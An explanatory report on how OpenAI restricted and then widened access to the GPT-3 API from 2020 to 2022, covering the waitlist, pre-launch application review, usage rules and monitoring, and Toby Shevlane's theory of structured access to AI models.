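# How OpenAI reviewed GPT-3 applications and widened access to its API, 2020–2022

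## Why did OpenAI restrict access to GPT-3, and how did it widen it?

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that continues a given piece of text. OpenAI, an AI company based in San Francisco, described it in May 2020 and began offering it to outside developers that June, without publishing the model. The company used a waitlist to choose which developers could try the model and a use-case review to choose which of their applications could launch. It ended the waitlist on 18 November 2021 and the review in autumn 2022. Accounts of when GPT-3 "opened" tend to be wrong because they confuse the end of the waitlist with the end of the review.

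### A model that stayed on OpenAI's servers

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. According to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), its predecessor GPT-2 worked in much the same way but had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, compared with 570 for GPT-3. The larger model was also more flexible. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reported that researchers could give GPT-3 a new task by writing an instruction and a few examples, with no further training. It also reported that people had difficulty telling GPT-3's news articles from human ones. GPT-3 could therefore serve many purposes, good and bad, and OpenAI could not list them all beforehand.

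Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own machines, retrain it, remove any filters that came with it and give copies to others. With an API (application programming interface), a developer's software sends text to OpenAI's servers and gets text back, but the weights stay on those servers. OpenAI can monitor the traffic and cut off a customer. Customers could adapt a model by training it on their own examples, but only through OpenAI's service, and they never received a copy of the model.

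OpenAI had released GPT-2, unlike GPT-3, as weights that people could download. During 2019 it published four successively larger versions, from 124 million parameters in February to the full 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that OpenAI held back the larger versions at first because it feared they would be used for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. OpenAI could not undo any of these releases, because it had no way to recall weights that people had already downloaded.

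Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, working with OpenAI, showed that GPT-2 could be misused by retraining versions of it to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI reported this in the post releasing the largest version of GPT-2, where it also said it had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chairman and chief technology officer, said "There's no undo button for open source" in Tech Brew's *On OpenAI’s 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman* (2020).

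*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes the GPT-2 method as staged release, in which a developer uses the time between stages to monitor for malicious use and research possible harms. For GPT-3, OpenAI applied the stages to users, opening the API to successively larger groups while monitoring what they did with it, a practice known as staged access. Toby Shevlane, a researcher at Oxford, later developed a general theory of this kind of controlled interaction in *Structured Access* (2022), presenting it as an alternative to handing over the software.

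### The case for an API

In the questions and answers attached to its launch post of 11 June 2020, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API rather than publishing the weights again. First, selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Second, the models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations other than big companies could have used the weights, whereas smaller ones could afford to call an API. Third, OpenAI could withdraw access if an application turned out to be harmful, which it could not do with a published model.

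The second reason supports offering an API but not keeping the weights private, since OpenAI could have offered the API and released the weights too. VentureBeat reported that GPT-3 needed more than 350 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has, but well within the means of a large company or a determined government. Only the concerns about revenue and misuse are reasons to withhold the model. A competitor with the weights could sell the same service, and OpenAI could not stop a malicious user who had them by closing an account.

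Either commercial interest or concern about harm would have been reason enough to keep the weights private, so OpenAI's choice of an API cannot show which motive was decisive. OpenAI's leaders acknowledged that money mattered. Vanian (2020), in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*, reported chief executive Sam Altman's view that the company had needed a for-profit arm to meet enormous computing bills; Altman also borrowed a line from Walt Disney about making money in order to make more films. The contrast with GPT-2 does not settle the question either, because GPT-3 was both the more worrying model and, as Brockman told Tech Brew, the first general-purpose system OpenAI had built that was "immediately commercially valuable".

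Decisions where the two motives conflict would be better evidence, and the waitlist looks like one, since OpenAI kept potential customers waiting for well over a year. Bakz Awan, who makes videos about GPT-3, said in *OpenAI Ends GPT-3 API Waitlist* (2021) that the company had "intentionally stunted growth" and deserved credit for it. He may be right, but a young company running a very large and costly model would also have had practical reasons to admit customers slowly.

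OpenAI's answer also compared the API only with open-sourcing GPT-3, though the company could have kept the model in the laboratory. SuperSummary's *Empire of AI*, a study guide to Karen Hao's 2025 book about OpenAI, recounts that safety staff thought the API was particularly dangerous because GPT-3 was good at writing code, and that the company launched it anyway. This second-hand account deserves some caution, but if it is right, some people inside OpenAI saw the API as the risky option, even though it looked restrained compared with the release of GPT-2.

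### The private beta and the waitlist

OpenAI opened the API as a private beta, a trial limited to users it had accepted. It promised to cut off obviously harmful uses such as harassment, spam, radicalisation and astroturfing (faking grassroots support), and admitted that it could not foresee all the consequences. VentureBeat reported that access was free for the first two months, but only for "qualified customers". Some organisations had already piloted the API, including the search company Algolia, the study-tool maker Quizlet, the forum site Reddit and researchers at the Middlebury Institute.

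Others signed up and waited. A month after the launch, Dynamically Typed's *One month in, GPT-3-powered OpenAI API demos take the web by storm* described invitations going out over several weeks, and *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* said OpenAI was "drip-feeding" the software to selected people who had asked for it. Demonstrations spread quickly on social media, which drew more attention to the queue.

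The restrictions affected researchers as much as companies. Academics had to submit a proposed use or product to join the waitlist, according to Synced's *As Its GPT-3 Model Wows the World* (2020), and Gary Marcus, a professor at New York University, had repeatedly asked for access without getting it. Raphaël Millière, a philosopher at Columbia University, got around the restrictions by putting his questions to GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game whose maker had access to the API. He thought this was a poor substitute because a serious assessment would need many trials per task, which most researchers could not run.

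As his detour shows, a waitlist controls only who gets direct access. AI Dungeon players could write prompts for GPT-3 without joining OpenAI's queue. Any developer OpenAI admitted could build a product that gave any number of people access to the model, and OpenAI would not have vetted them. To control what those people could do, the company had to review the product as well as the developer.

### When did OpenAI announce mandatory review?

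The first public sign of such a check came in the summer of 2020, when Altman responded to criticism from Jerome Pesenti, Facebook's head of AI. Pesenti had attacked a GPT-3 tweet generator for producing harmfully biased sentences and suggested that OpenAI had released the API too early. Altman replied that OpenAI shared the concern, and that this was largely why it had begun with a limited trial and required a "safety review before apps can go live". Synced quoted the reply on 4 August.

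OpenAI took longer to update its written policy. A blog's copy of the launch post, *OpenAI API* (2020), is dated 31 July. In its answer about misuse, OpenAI promised to end access for uses that caused physical or mental harm, mentioned its research into misuse, and said it had "individually vetted" the users of the private beta. There is no mention of reviewing applications before they launched. Other parts of this copy match passages that VentureBeat quoted in June, so the text had probably changed little, if at all, since the API's launch.

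The version that OpenAI updated on 18 September includes a rule that the July copy lacks: "We have a mandatory production review process before proposed applications can go live." If the July copy was current, OpenAI added the rule to its published answers between 31 July and 18 September 2020. By 4 August at the latest, Altman had also announced that OpenAI would review applications.

In July, OpenAI had named harmful uses it would stop, and it expected to "expand and refine" the list. By September, it was limiting access to "approved customers and use cases" and expected to broaden the range of uses it could approve. Developers now had to fit an approved category, whereas previously, once admitted, they only had to avoid the forbidden ones. OpenAI also reserved the right to cut off applications whose developers had done too little to stop misuse by their own users. It was most wary of open-ended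 applications, which let people generate large amounts of text from prompts they chose.

The September text also describes a separate academic access programme, in which outside researchers studied the models and their possible misuse. OpenAI had begun with "a very limited number" of researchers and already had results from partners at the Middlebury Institute, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Tens of thousands of people had applied to the programme, and OpenAI was giving priority to work on fairness and representation.

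### Growth behind the waitlist

On 22 September 2020 OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, its main investor, for use in Microsoft's own products. Microsoft (2020) called the licence exclusive, but OpenAI (2020) stated that the deal had "no impact" on other developers' access through its API, and Microsoft confirmed that OpenAI would continue to offer that access. OpenAI also said it had received tens of thousands of applications for API access, but did not say whether that figure included the academic applicants it had counted four days earlier.

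Microsoft's licence also affected control over access, because it let a second company build on GPT-3. By November 2021, VentureBeat reported, Microsoft had launched the Azure OpenAI Service to provide the model to business customers, so OpenAI's waitlist was no longer the only way to get access.

Use of the API grew quickly. In *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), published that March, OpenAI reported more than 300 applications, tens of thousands of developers and an average of 4.5 billion generated words a day. It offered API access for hackathons and invited developers to build tools for education, health care and climate science. OpenAI also said in the post that it reviewed all applications and approved for launch only those that used GPT-3 responsibly.

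Three hundred applications is a small number compared with tens of thousands of developers. Some of the difference must come from developers who were only experimenting or had not finished building anything. OpenAI did not publish a count of refusals alongside these figures, so we can't use them to judge how strict its review was. They do show that access to GPT-3 was very different in practice from permission to release an application, since a developer could have access for months and still have nothing that the public could use.

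### What changed on 18 November 2021

OpenAI removed the waitlist on 18 November 2021. From that day, developers in supported countries could sign up and start experimenting immediately. OpenAI still limited access to those countries, monitored for misuse and reviewed applications before launch.

On content, the company became more explicit. OpenAI (2021) listed nine categories that users must not knowingly generate, or allow others to generate:

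- hate, harassment and violence
- self-harm
- adult content, apart from sex education and wellness
- political content meant to influence the political process or serve a campaign
- spam, deception and malware

On the same day that OpenAI let in more people, it also spelled out more things they could not do. It had already named harassment, deception and spam in 2020, and it pointed out that hate speech had always been against its rules. Its 2020 answers about misuse had not mentioned political campaigning, self-harm, adult content or malware by name. OpenAI said it banned adult content because its system could not reliably tell harmful material from acceptable material, and it hoped to allow some uses later, as its filters improved.

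OpenAI attributed the decision to "safety progress", including the Instruct Series models, which followed instructions better than the original GPT-3, and tools for more truthful question-answering, which let developers supply documents for the model to draw on. OpenAI also offered a free content filter that classified text as safe, sensitive or unsafe. In March it had said that the filter was set to err on the side of caution, which meant more false alarms. It was still testing more specialised filters with some customers.

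OpenAI did not publish a threshold that these safeguards had passed, or a measurement of how much they had reduced misuse. Peter Welinder, its vice-president of products and partnerships, told Axios (*OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open*, 2021) that the rate of misuse the company had identified was "really, really low", but this rate did not include any misuse it had missed. Axios said that ending the waitlist should help OpenAI's business grow, while Welinder argued that the company could learn to handle safety problems while the stakes were fairly low. OpenAI was again giving safety reasons for a decision that also suited it commercially, as it had when it first decided to build an API.

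Developers in supported countries could now sign up without individual approval, but they still needed OpenAI's approval to launch a product. That day's news could have led many readers to believe, wrongly, that review had ended altogether. *OpenAI Ends GPT-3 API Waitlist* announced that the API was now "open to everyone" and that "individual access approval is no longer necessary". IT Pro's *OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available* said it was unclear whether OpenAI would still review developers project by project. IT Pro had asked the company but did not receive a reply in time.

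OpenAI still reviewed applications after it removed the API's waitlist in November 2021, but its announcement made this easy to miss. OpenAI put the absence of a waitlist in the headline and mentioned review in passing, as one of several things its safety work allowed it to do. Axios reported the same day that developers would "still need OpenAI's approval for production-scale applications". In March 2022, OpenAI was still listing "review of use cases" among the ways it kept track of how people used its models.

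## How was an application reviewed, and when did review end?

Developers admitted to the API could build and test an application freely, but they needed OpenAI's approval before more than a handful of people used it. From 25 October 2022 they could launch without waiting for approval, and from 9 November 2022 they no longer had to tell OpenAI about their applications.

### When did an application need approval?

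By August 2021, OpenAI counted an application as live once it served the API's outputs to more than five people, according to Packt's *Going live*, part of a handbook for developers. Colleagues counted too, so a company needed approval even to test a tool on six or more of its own staff. If a developer launched without approval, OpenAI could immediately revoke their API key, the code that gave their software access to the model, and could permanently block their account.

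*What it takes to build a product with OpenAI GPT-3*, a developer's guide from the waitlist period, compares the review process to Apple's App Store approval process, except that developers could host GPT-3 applications anywhere. According to the guide, developers needed approval for each new feature they added to an approved application.

### What did a developer have to submit?

OpenAI called its form the Pre-Launch Review Request and later replaced it with a simpler one, probably in March 2022. Developers gave their contact details and a LinkedIn profile, confirmed that they had read the guidelines, and described the application in no more than five lines. They also estimated how much they would use the API. Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, cost about $60 per million tokens. OpenAI gave developers a token quota, so it could limit an application's growth as well as decide whether it launched.

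Next came a video of up to two minutes for each feature. It had to show the application handling several inputs, at least one of them irrelevant or inappropriate, so that a reviewer could see what happened when a user did not cooperate. The rest of the form dealt with risk:

- the most text a user could enter, not counting anything the application added behind the scenes
- the most tokens the model could return
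- a few example prompts
- the intended users, and the terms of any free trial
- safeguards, such as content filters, human checks, labels on AI-generated text and rate limits (caps on how often someone can use the application)

OpenAI promised to reply, typically within two business days, with an approval, a request for more information or "in some cases a turndown". The two days were only a target, and one developer recalled "long delays for the approval" in *New Open AI App Review Process*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

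In September 2020 OpenAI published five questions that its reviewers asked: whether OpenAI currently supported the use, how open-ended the application was, how risky it was, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and who the end users were. The form gave reviewers information to help answer each question.

OpenAI judged applications mainly on safety, and originality hardly mattered. When jkane asked in *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?* whether safety was the main test, an OpenAI employee said that it was. She added that a high-level summary of the system was enough, and that OpenAI tried to give feedback with a refusal so that the developer could change the product. The guidelines defined safety broadly. *Exploring GPT-3* (Tingiris, 2021) quotes a definition that covers physical, psychological and social harm, with misinformation as one example.

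The requirements were in the guidelines, and the form added none. Developers in jkane's thread wanted to see successful requests because the guidelines were unclear about borderline cases. One of them could not tell whether a grey-area application was likely to pass or would almost certainly fail without an exceptional defence.

### Why did open-endedness matter so much?

OpenAI called open-endedness a key factor in its decisions. An application that writes anything on request can also write spam or propaganda, and it could give people OpenAI had never vetted access to GPT-3, as AI Dungeon had. The developer's guide prohibited any application that gave people without API keys a re-creation of the API or of OpenAI's web page for trying out prompts.

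Open-ended applications were also harder to review, because a reviewer had only a few minutes of video and a few sample prompts. These fairly represented what an application would do if it only picked keywords out of a passage, but they gave the reviewer little idea of what later users would ask for if the application could write anything.

OpenAI suggested several constraints that could make an application safer. Some narrowed what it could produce, such as limits on topic and the length of inputs and outputs. Others were meant to catch or deter misuse, including filters, human checks, restrictions on who could use the application, and active monitoring. By March 2021 OpenAI required developers to add safeguards such as rate limits, user verification or human checks before launch. It also "red teamed" applications, probing them for weaknesses as an attacker would.

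OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) explains that the company limited the length of outputs because it feared their use in influence operations, which had in the past involved people writing long misleading articles by hand. The company later came to doubt that the limits helped.

### Which uses did OpenAI allow?

According to Shevlane, who cites OpenAI's documentation from 2021, OpenAI considered some uses generally safe, such as extracting keywords, and disallowed others, such as spam. It judged the rest case by case, based on factors such as how sensitive the subject was.

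The classes indicated the likely result, but even applications in the safest class had to go through review. Packt's *Exploring GPT-3* describes a question-answering application that could draw only on a file of answers supplied by its developer. Under the August 2021 guidelines it counted as "Almost-always approvable", but the book warns that this did not guarantee approval.

The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) shows that the company revised the rules often. It added detailed requirements for case-by-case uses on 12 March 2021 and rules on code generation on 4 August. On 15 November it changed the list of uses it almost always approved and the list of uses it disallowed. A rule quoted without a date may therefore have applied for only a few months.

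In *Confused with the use case guideline*, an undated forum thread probably from between March and November 2021, a developer quotes one such rule, under which OpenAI sometimes approved summarisers if users could enter no more than 150 tokens, about a hundred words, and a content filter blocked unsafe text. The developer asked whether the limit applied to a user's total input or to each API call. After a reply, they concluded that an application might be allowed to split 600 tokens across four calls. If so, the limit did little to restrict how much text someone could summarise.

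Social media was harder to classify. On 26 February 2021 OpenAI clarified that it did not permit tweet and Instagram generators, the kind of application Pesenti had criticised the previous summer. Yet Shevlane gives social media posts as an example of a use that OpenAI judged case by case. Both could be right if OpenAI refused tools that wrote posts from scratch but would consider others. A forum member similarly argued in *Can you use GPT-3 to help users write social content?* that a tool for improving a user's own draft would respect the intent of the rules. OpenAI's *Sharing & Publication Policy*, which probably dates from 2022, required developers to get approval before starting work on social media applications. They could still demonstrate their ideas at hackathons or to investors, provided they made clear that OpenAI had not approved the ideas for launch.

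The rules on chatbots were confusing. In *Safety guidance*, a forum thread that probably dates from 2021, an OpenAI employee described open-ended chatbots as "a disallowed use case". A developer then quoted the guidelines, which banned flirtatious, romantic and sexual chatbots but set a very high bar for general friendship bots. OpenAI occasionally approved other social chatbots if the developer could reliably confine them to specified topics. An open-ended chatbot was unlikely to be approved under either reading.

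In *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, OpenAI explained that a chatbot might give false information in a medical emergency, encourage self-harm or incite violence. The developer who had asked was not persuaded. Their chatbot was a character in a game, where they thought a false statement would do no harm, and they suspected that OpenAI had banned romantic conversation to avoid bad publicity. They also complained that the rules had changed halfway through development and no longer allowed their application. Another developer in the thread had tested a general-knowledge chatbot without a content filter and was shocked when it repeatedly called racist words acceptable.

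The objection about games is partly right, because the same sentence can be harmless in a story and dangerous as medical advice. But a user can talk to a fictional character about a real problem, and a reviewer could not know in advance how many users would.

### How would two chatbots have fared?

According to Shevlane, OpenAI's documentation indicated that OpenAI would probably accept a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions. He shows how a developer could build one without retraining GPT-3. The application adds each user's question to the end of a fixed template containing three sample questions with answers. Two are about mathematics, and their answers are that the long side of a triangle is the hypotenuse and that a whole number is an integer. The third asks who the Democratic candidate was in the 1996 US presidential election, and the sample answer is an apology that the chatbot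 only answers questions about mathematics.

GPT-3 tends to continue the pattern in its template, so it should answer a question about prime numbers and refuse one about cooking, even though the template never mentions cooking. An unrestricted chatbot has no such template, or has one that allows conversation about anything.

Suppose one developer offers the mathematics chatbot to students with accounts, and another offers an unrestricted chatbot to anyone who visits a website. The table shows how the reviewers' five questions would apply to both under the 2021 rules.

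| Question | Mathematics chatbot | Unrestricted chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a supported use? | Probably | No, or only after clearing a very high bar |
| How open-ended is it? | One subject, with a refusal for everything else | Any subject a user raises |
| How risky is it? | Mainly wrong answers to mathematics questions | Bad medical advice, distress, incitement, emotional attachment |
| How will the developer address misuse? | The template, plus short inputs and outputs | A content filter and rate limits |
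| Who are the end users? | Students with accounts | Anyone, including children |

The mathematics chatbot could still fail, because its template is only text and a user might type something that leads GPT-3 away from the pattern. The video of an inappropriate input would be useful here, especially if the developer tried a question unlike the one about the election. If the chatbot answered it, the developer could add more sample refusals, shorten the input or check each answer's topic before showing it.

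A content filter would help the unrestricted chatbot less. It might block abuse, but the chatbot could still give polite but wrong medical advice. Accounts and rate limits would make misuse slower and easier to trace, but wouldn't change what the chatbot could talk about. A reliable limit on topics was the change most likely to win approval, but it would turn the chatbot into a different product.

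Approval also depended on the developer keeping the template. Shevlane points out that OpenAI could monitor the prompts an application sent, so it could in theory notice if a developer made the chatbot more open-ended than promised.

### When did review end?

Developers still needed approval before launch after OpenAI renamed and reorganised its guidelines in 2021 and 2022. According to its changelog, the company renamed its "Use case guidelines" as "Usage guidelines" on 15 November 2021, three days before the waitlist ended, and added a section on content. It reorganised them under the name "App Review" on 9 March 2022 and grouped the requirements by type of application on 7 June.

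The first major change came on 25 October 2022, when OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval after they submitted an application, as long as they complied with its policies. OpenAI's short App Registration form seems to belong to this stage. Developers wrote roughly two sentences, linked to a screen recording and confirmed that they were following the rules. They no longer had to show an inappropriate input or list their limits on text, but they did have to send end-user IDs, codes that let OpenAI trace a request to a particular user of an application.

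Developers in *New Open AI App Review Process* welcomed the speed but saw that they now carried more of the risk. One worried about spending months on a product and learning only after launch that they had misunderstood the rules. Under the old system, any refusal would have come before the product had customers.

OpenAI stopped requiring approval before launch on 25 October 2022. On 9 November it also dropped registration, the last remaining paperwork, and said it would use automated and manual methods to look for violations.

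OpenAI ended pre-launch review before March 2023, though some accounts give that month because OpenAI publicised the change then. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, published on 1 March, listed the removal among changes of the past six months, which agrees with the changelog. TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data*, published the same day, reported that the company "will remove" the review, as if it were still in force.

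OpenAI said better automated monitoring had made the change possible. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that OpenAI had already been approving most applications, and contrasted the new system with one where developers had to "wait in a queue". This was the queue for review, not the API waitlist. TechCrunch noted that automation would reduce the work of OpenAI's reviewers and let the company take on more applications while it was under pressure to make a profit.

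### What changed when monitoring replaced review?

OpenAI had monitored applications throughout the review period, and monitoring was the only check that remained after review ended. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how monitoring worked in March 2023. OpenAI used automated classifiers to find content that might break its rules, and human reviewers checked that the classifiers were working and studied how people used the models. OpenAI could warn or temporarily suspend users who repeatedly broke the rules, and ban them in severe cases.

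*How good is GPT at writing political speeches for the White House?* (2024) reproduces one such warning, sent by email. The researchers had used GPT to generate political speeches, and OpenAI told them that its policies restricted political campaigning and lobbying. It gave them three days to fix the problem or risk suspension. The warning came after the model had received the forbidden requests, whereas a reviewer might have turned down the project before it began.

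Unlike review, monitoring covers what people actually do with an application. A developer chose what to put in a demonstration video and could change the product after approval. But some of what reviewers asked about does not appear in API traffic. In 2021 OpenAI disallowed applications that misled users into thinking a person had written the responses, as one of its employees explained to Harish in *Is mention of OpenAI/GPT-3 mandatory for an approved app?*. A classifier run on prompts and responses cannot detect whether the developer has told users on the application's web page that they are talking to a machine.

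OpenAI also relaxed some of its rules. A copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023), dated 15 February, has no general ban on open-ended chatbots. It requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI and sets further conditions for those that imitate real people or work in fields such as medicine. Two weeks later, OpenAI's announcement featured My AI, a "friendly, customizable chatbot" for Snapchat subscribers. An application like that would have been very hard to get approved in 2021, so the end of review alone cannot explain why developers could now launch one.

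Many of the old safeguards have become advice. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* still recommends human checks, user accounts, and limits on inputs and outputs. It also recommends identifiers for individual users, which are now optional. Under the policies that took effect on 20 November 2026, OpenAI still requires approval for national security and law enforcement uses, and for any service that gives third parties direct access to its models. An application does not need approval merely because it uses a model to run its features.

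## What is structured access, and how far did the GPT-3 API fit it?

OpenAI could review applications, and later relax its rules, because developers used GPT-3 on its servers and never held a copy. Toby Shevlane turned this arrangement into a general approach that he called structured access. Under this approach, the developer of an AI system lets people use it through a controlled interaction that limits what they can do with it and their ability to modify or copy it. He gave GPT-3 as an early example, and it fits his definition well. But in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a summary of his paper, Shevlane also named two ways such arrangements needed to improve. OpenAI decided for itself which applications to permit, and outside researchers needed deeper access to the model.

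### Why isn't it enough to withhold some of the information?

AI researchers had been debating "publication norms", meaning which code, models and findings to publish and which to keep back. Shevlane thought this question was too narrow, because software is both information and a tool. People can inspect a file of model weights, copy it and pass it on. They can also run it on the right computer to finish an essay or sort social media posts by their politics.

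Withholding information works well for separate facts. For example, a hospital can disclose one part of a patient's record and keep the rest private. Software is more like a set of instructions with many uses, and the harmful uses require the same knowledge as the good ones. Shevlane argues that there is "no sweet spot" where a user knows enough for the good uses but not the harmful ones.

His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot built by researchers at Microsoft. They worried that it would say offensive things, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. People couldn't use the chatbot at all unless they found a substitute for that code online, and then they could use it without restriction, including to generate offensive replies. Withholding the code may have put off some careless users, but it could not block offensive replies while allowing harmless ones.

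Disclosure also can't be reversed, and recipients can pass the information on. This is a serious problem when nobody can predict what a technology will do. Shevlane cites the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that a technology's effects become clear only once it is too late to undo them. A developer that keeps control of the model can narrow or withdraw access when it learns of a problem.

He therefore proposes that developers let people use the tool but keep the information to themselves. He compares this to a keycard that opens only certain rooms in a building. Some biology laboratories already do something similar. They screen orders for DNA and print it themselves, so customers get the DNA without controlling the machine.

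### Use controls, and the controls that protect them

Structured access needs two kinds of control. One kind, use controls, governs who may use a system and for what. A developer can build these into the software or into the procedure for getting access. For example, a developer who doesn't want a language model used for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from its training data (a software control) or vet users and turn away anyone who plans to use it that way (a procedural control).

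Modification and reproduction controls stop people from getting around the use controls by altering the system or building their own version. If the developer removed the medical text from the training data but then published the weights and training code, a user could retrain the model on medical text, or repeat the original training with that text put back. Vetting would fail too, because someone with a copy could share it with people the developer had turned away.

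Developers can try to protect a model that runs on the user's own hardware. Shevlane describes methods that make a model stop working properly if anyone changes its weights, or that require a secret key. He considers this "an uphill struggle", although it may be necessary for products such as self-driving cars, which can't rely on an internet connection. He prefers to keep the model on the developer's servers, where the developer can also see how people use it.

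This is why he classes GPT-2's release as selective disclosure, even though OpenAI published the smaller versions first. Limiting size was a crude control, since the smaller models were worse at harmless tasks as well as harmful ones. OpenAI also could not control how people modified the models once they had downloaded the weights.

The GPT-3 API had both kinds of control:

| Measure | Type of control | What it limited |
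|---|---|---|
| Waitlist | Use control, procedural | Who could use the API |
| Use-case review | Use control, procedural | Which applications could launch |
| Token quotas | Use control, procedural; also a reproduction control | How much text an application could generate, and how much anyone could collect to train a copy |
| Monitoring | Use control, procedural | What developers did after they got access |
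| Content filter | Use control, in software | Which outputs reached users |
| Withheld weights | Modification and reproduction control | Whether anyone could alter or copy the model without OpenAI |

The other measures depended on OpenAI withholding the weights. If it had released them, a developer who failed the review could have run GPT-3 elsewhere. OpenAI kept the weights private even after it ended the waitlist and the review, so it could still monitor customers and cut them off.

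An API does not keep everything about a model secret. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* notes that outsiders used a testing tool from EleutherAI, a research collective, to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models behind the API. A customer could also use a model's answers to train another model, which is why Shevlane treats quotas as a possible defence against copying. OpenAI's usage policies now also prohibit customers from using its models' outputs to train substitutes for those models.

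### Is an API open or closed?

Access through an API falls between fully closed and fully open release. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* describes six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. GPT-2 began as a staged release, and GPT-3 was available through an API. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) uses the same scale to argue that open versus closed is a false dichotomy.

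Solaiman distinguishes who gets access to a model from the level of access they get. When OpenAI removed the waitlist in November 2021, it changed who could use GPT-3 but not the level of access. Access went from gated to largely public, but developers could still use the model only through the API.

A more open release can be harder to use than a more closed one. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between making a model available and making it accessible. It estimates that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large model whose weights Meta published, takes at least eight specialised processors costing $200,000 in total, plus servers. GPT-4's weights are private, but its users need no such hardware because OpenAI runs the model for them. This supports OpenAI's argument in 2020 that an API would help smaller organisations.

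### Does structured access give the developer too much power?

Shevlane acknowledges the objection that structured access centralises power in AI developers. They may make bad decisions about who gets which capabilities, particularly if they have a commercial interest in selling access, and they may not have to answer to anyone for them.

His first reply is that other people could set the rules. Governments or independent civil society bodies could set standards for access to AI systems, much as governments already forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. He also suggests a shared platform that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who should have access to which capabilities. For GPT-3, he proposed that OpenAI could delegate decisions about applications to "a trusted and neutral third party".

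OpenAI did not do this during the review period. It wrote the guidelines, judged applications against them, and earned money from the developers it approved. A developer whose application no longer fitted the rules could complain on OpenAI's forum, but the company had the final say. Shevlane's reply shows that structured access need not concentrate power in the developer, but it did with GPT-3.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the whole approach, including Shevlane's and Solaiman's work. It describes their proposals as decisions a developer makes about its own interface, and suggests that regulators should run the access tiers instead. This is a fair criticism of how OpenAI ran GPT-3, but it is less fair to Shevlane, who had suggested outside decision-makers himself.

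His second reply is that publishing a model lets everyone use it as they like but gives nobody power over how others use it. Publication can make collective control harder, because a community can't enforce its rules on people who have their own copies.

He is right about that, but GPT-3's users had neither the freedom nor the power. The freedom alone would also have been valuable. It would have let Gary Marcus, who had asked for access and not received it, test GPT-3 even if he had no say over what other people did with it.

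Shevlane also doubts that publishing AI systems would mainly help people with little power. He points out that if handcuffs became widely available, the police would still hold the power to make arrests, and that an employee can't decide to use workplace surveillance software on their boss. The argument is convincing for surveillance but weaker for a writing tool, which could be as useful to a student or a small charity as to a government. GPT-3's size is a better reason to doubt that publishing it would have spread its benefits evenly, since few people could have run it.

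### How much could outside researchers learn?

Researchers could learn a good deal about GPT-3 by sending it text and studying the replies. Shevlane mentions studies of its truthfulness and biases. OpenAI later let users fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. Users could also obtain embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. But researchers who want to know why a model gives an answer may need to examine the calculations inside it.

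He suggests several ways to allow this without handing over the weights. A researcher could send in code for OpenAI to run on the model and get back only the results, as some researchers do with private health data. OpenAI could also offer copies of the model from earlier stages of training, or give approved researchers special logins. But the more researchers can see, the more they may learn about how to copy the model.

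Later work has asked for much the same things. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) adds that researchers need older models, which companies often withdraw, and "base models", which have not yet been trained to behave in particular ways. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) found that APIs still lacked the depth and flexibility that many kinds of research require.

The problem also affects the outside experts who test models for dangerous capabilities. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that these experts often get only "black-box" access, which lets them question a model and read its answers but not examine its internal workings. They may also have little time; two outside groups had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

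Charnock and colleagues describe two deeper levels of access. "Grey-box" access reveals some of a model's internal workings, and "white-box" access reveals all of them and allows fine-tuning. Like Shevlane, they think an API could provide some of this access without giving testers the weights. They also note that log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible token, make tests more precise but can help an outsider work out a model's design. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not provide log-probabilities.

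Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies that sign it should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code does not define the term, so companies still have a lot of discretion.

Academics now have more programmes to apply to than they did in 2020. *After the Award* (2026) covers ten, including OpenAI's Researcher Access Program and several that offer credits or subscriptions. Credits reduce the cost of using a model but don't let researchers examine its internals.

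### Where has approval before access returned?

OpenAI no longer reviews every application, but in 2026 it required approval for some models and some uses.

OpenAI's models refuse some cybersecurity requests because attackers could use the answers. Under Daybreak, approved defenders get fewer refusals. OpenAI introduced Daybreak's two tiers, Blue and Red, on 7 August. Blue covers work such as analysing malware and checking fixes, while Red allows more advanced testing and access to specialised models. Red users need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, which followed on 5 November.

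When vetting applicants for Daybreak, OpenAI considers their identity and trustworthiness, what they intend to do, the risks, and whether they can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. It approves a type of work rather than a finished product. Customers may use Daybreak only for their own security work and may not build it into anything they offer to the public. This ban largely spares OpenAI from having to predict what the public would do with each application, as GPT-3's reviewers had to.

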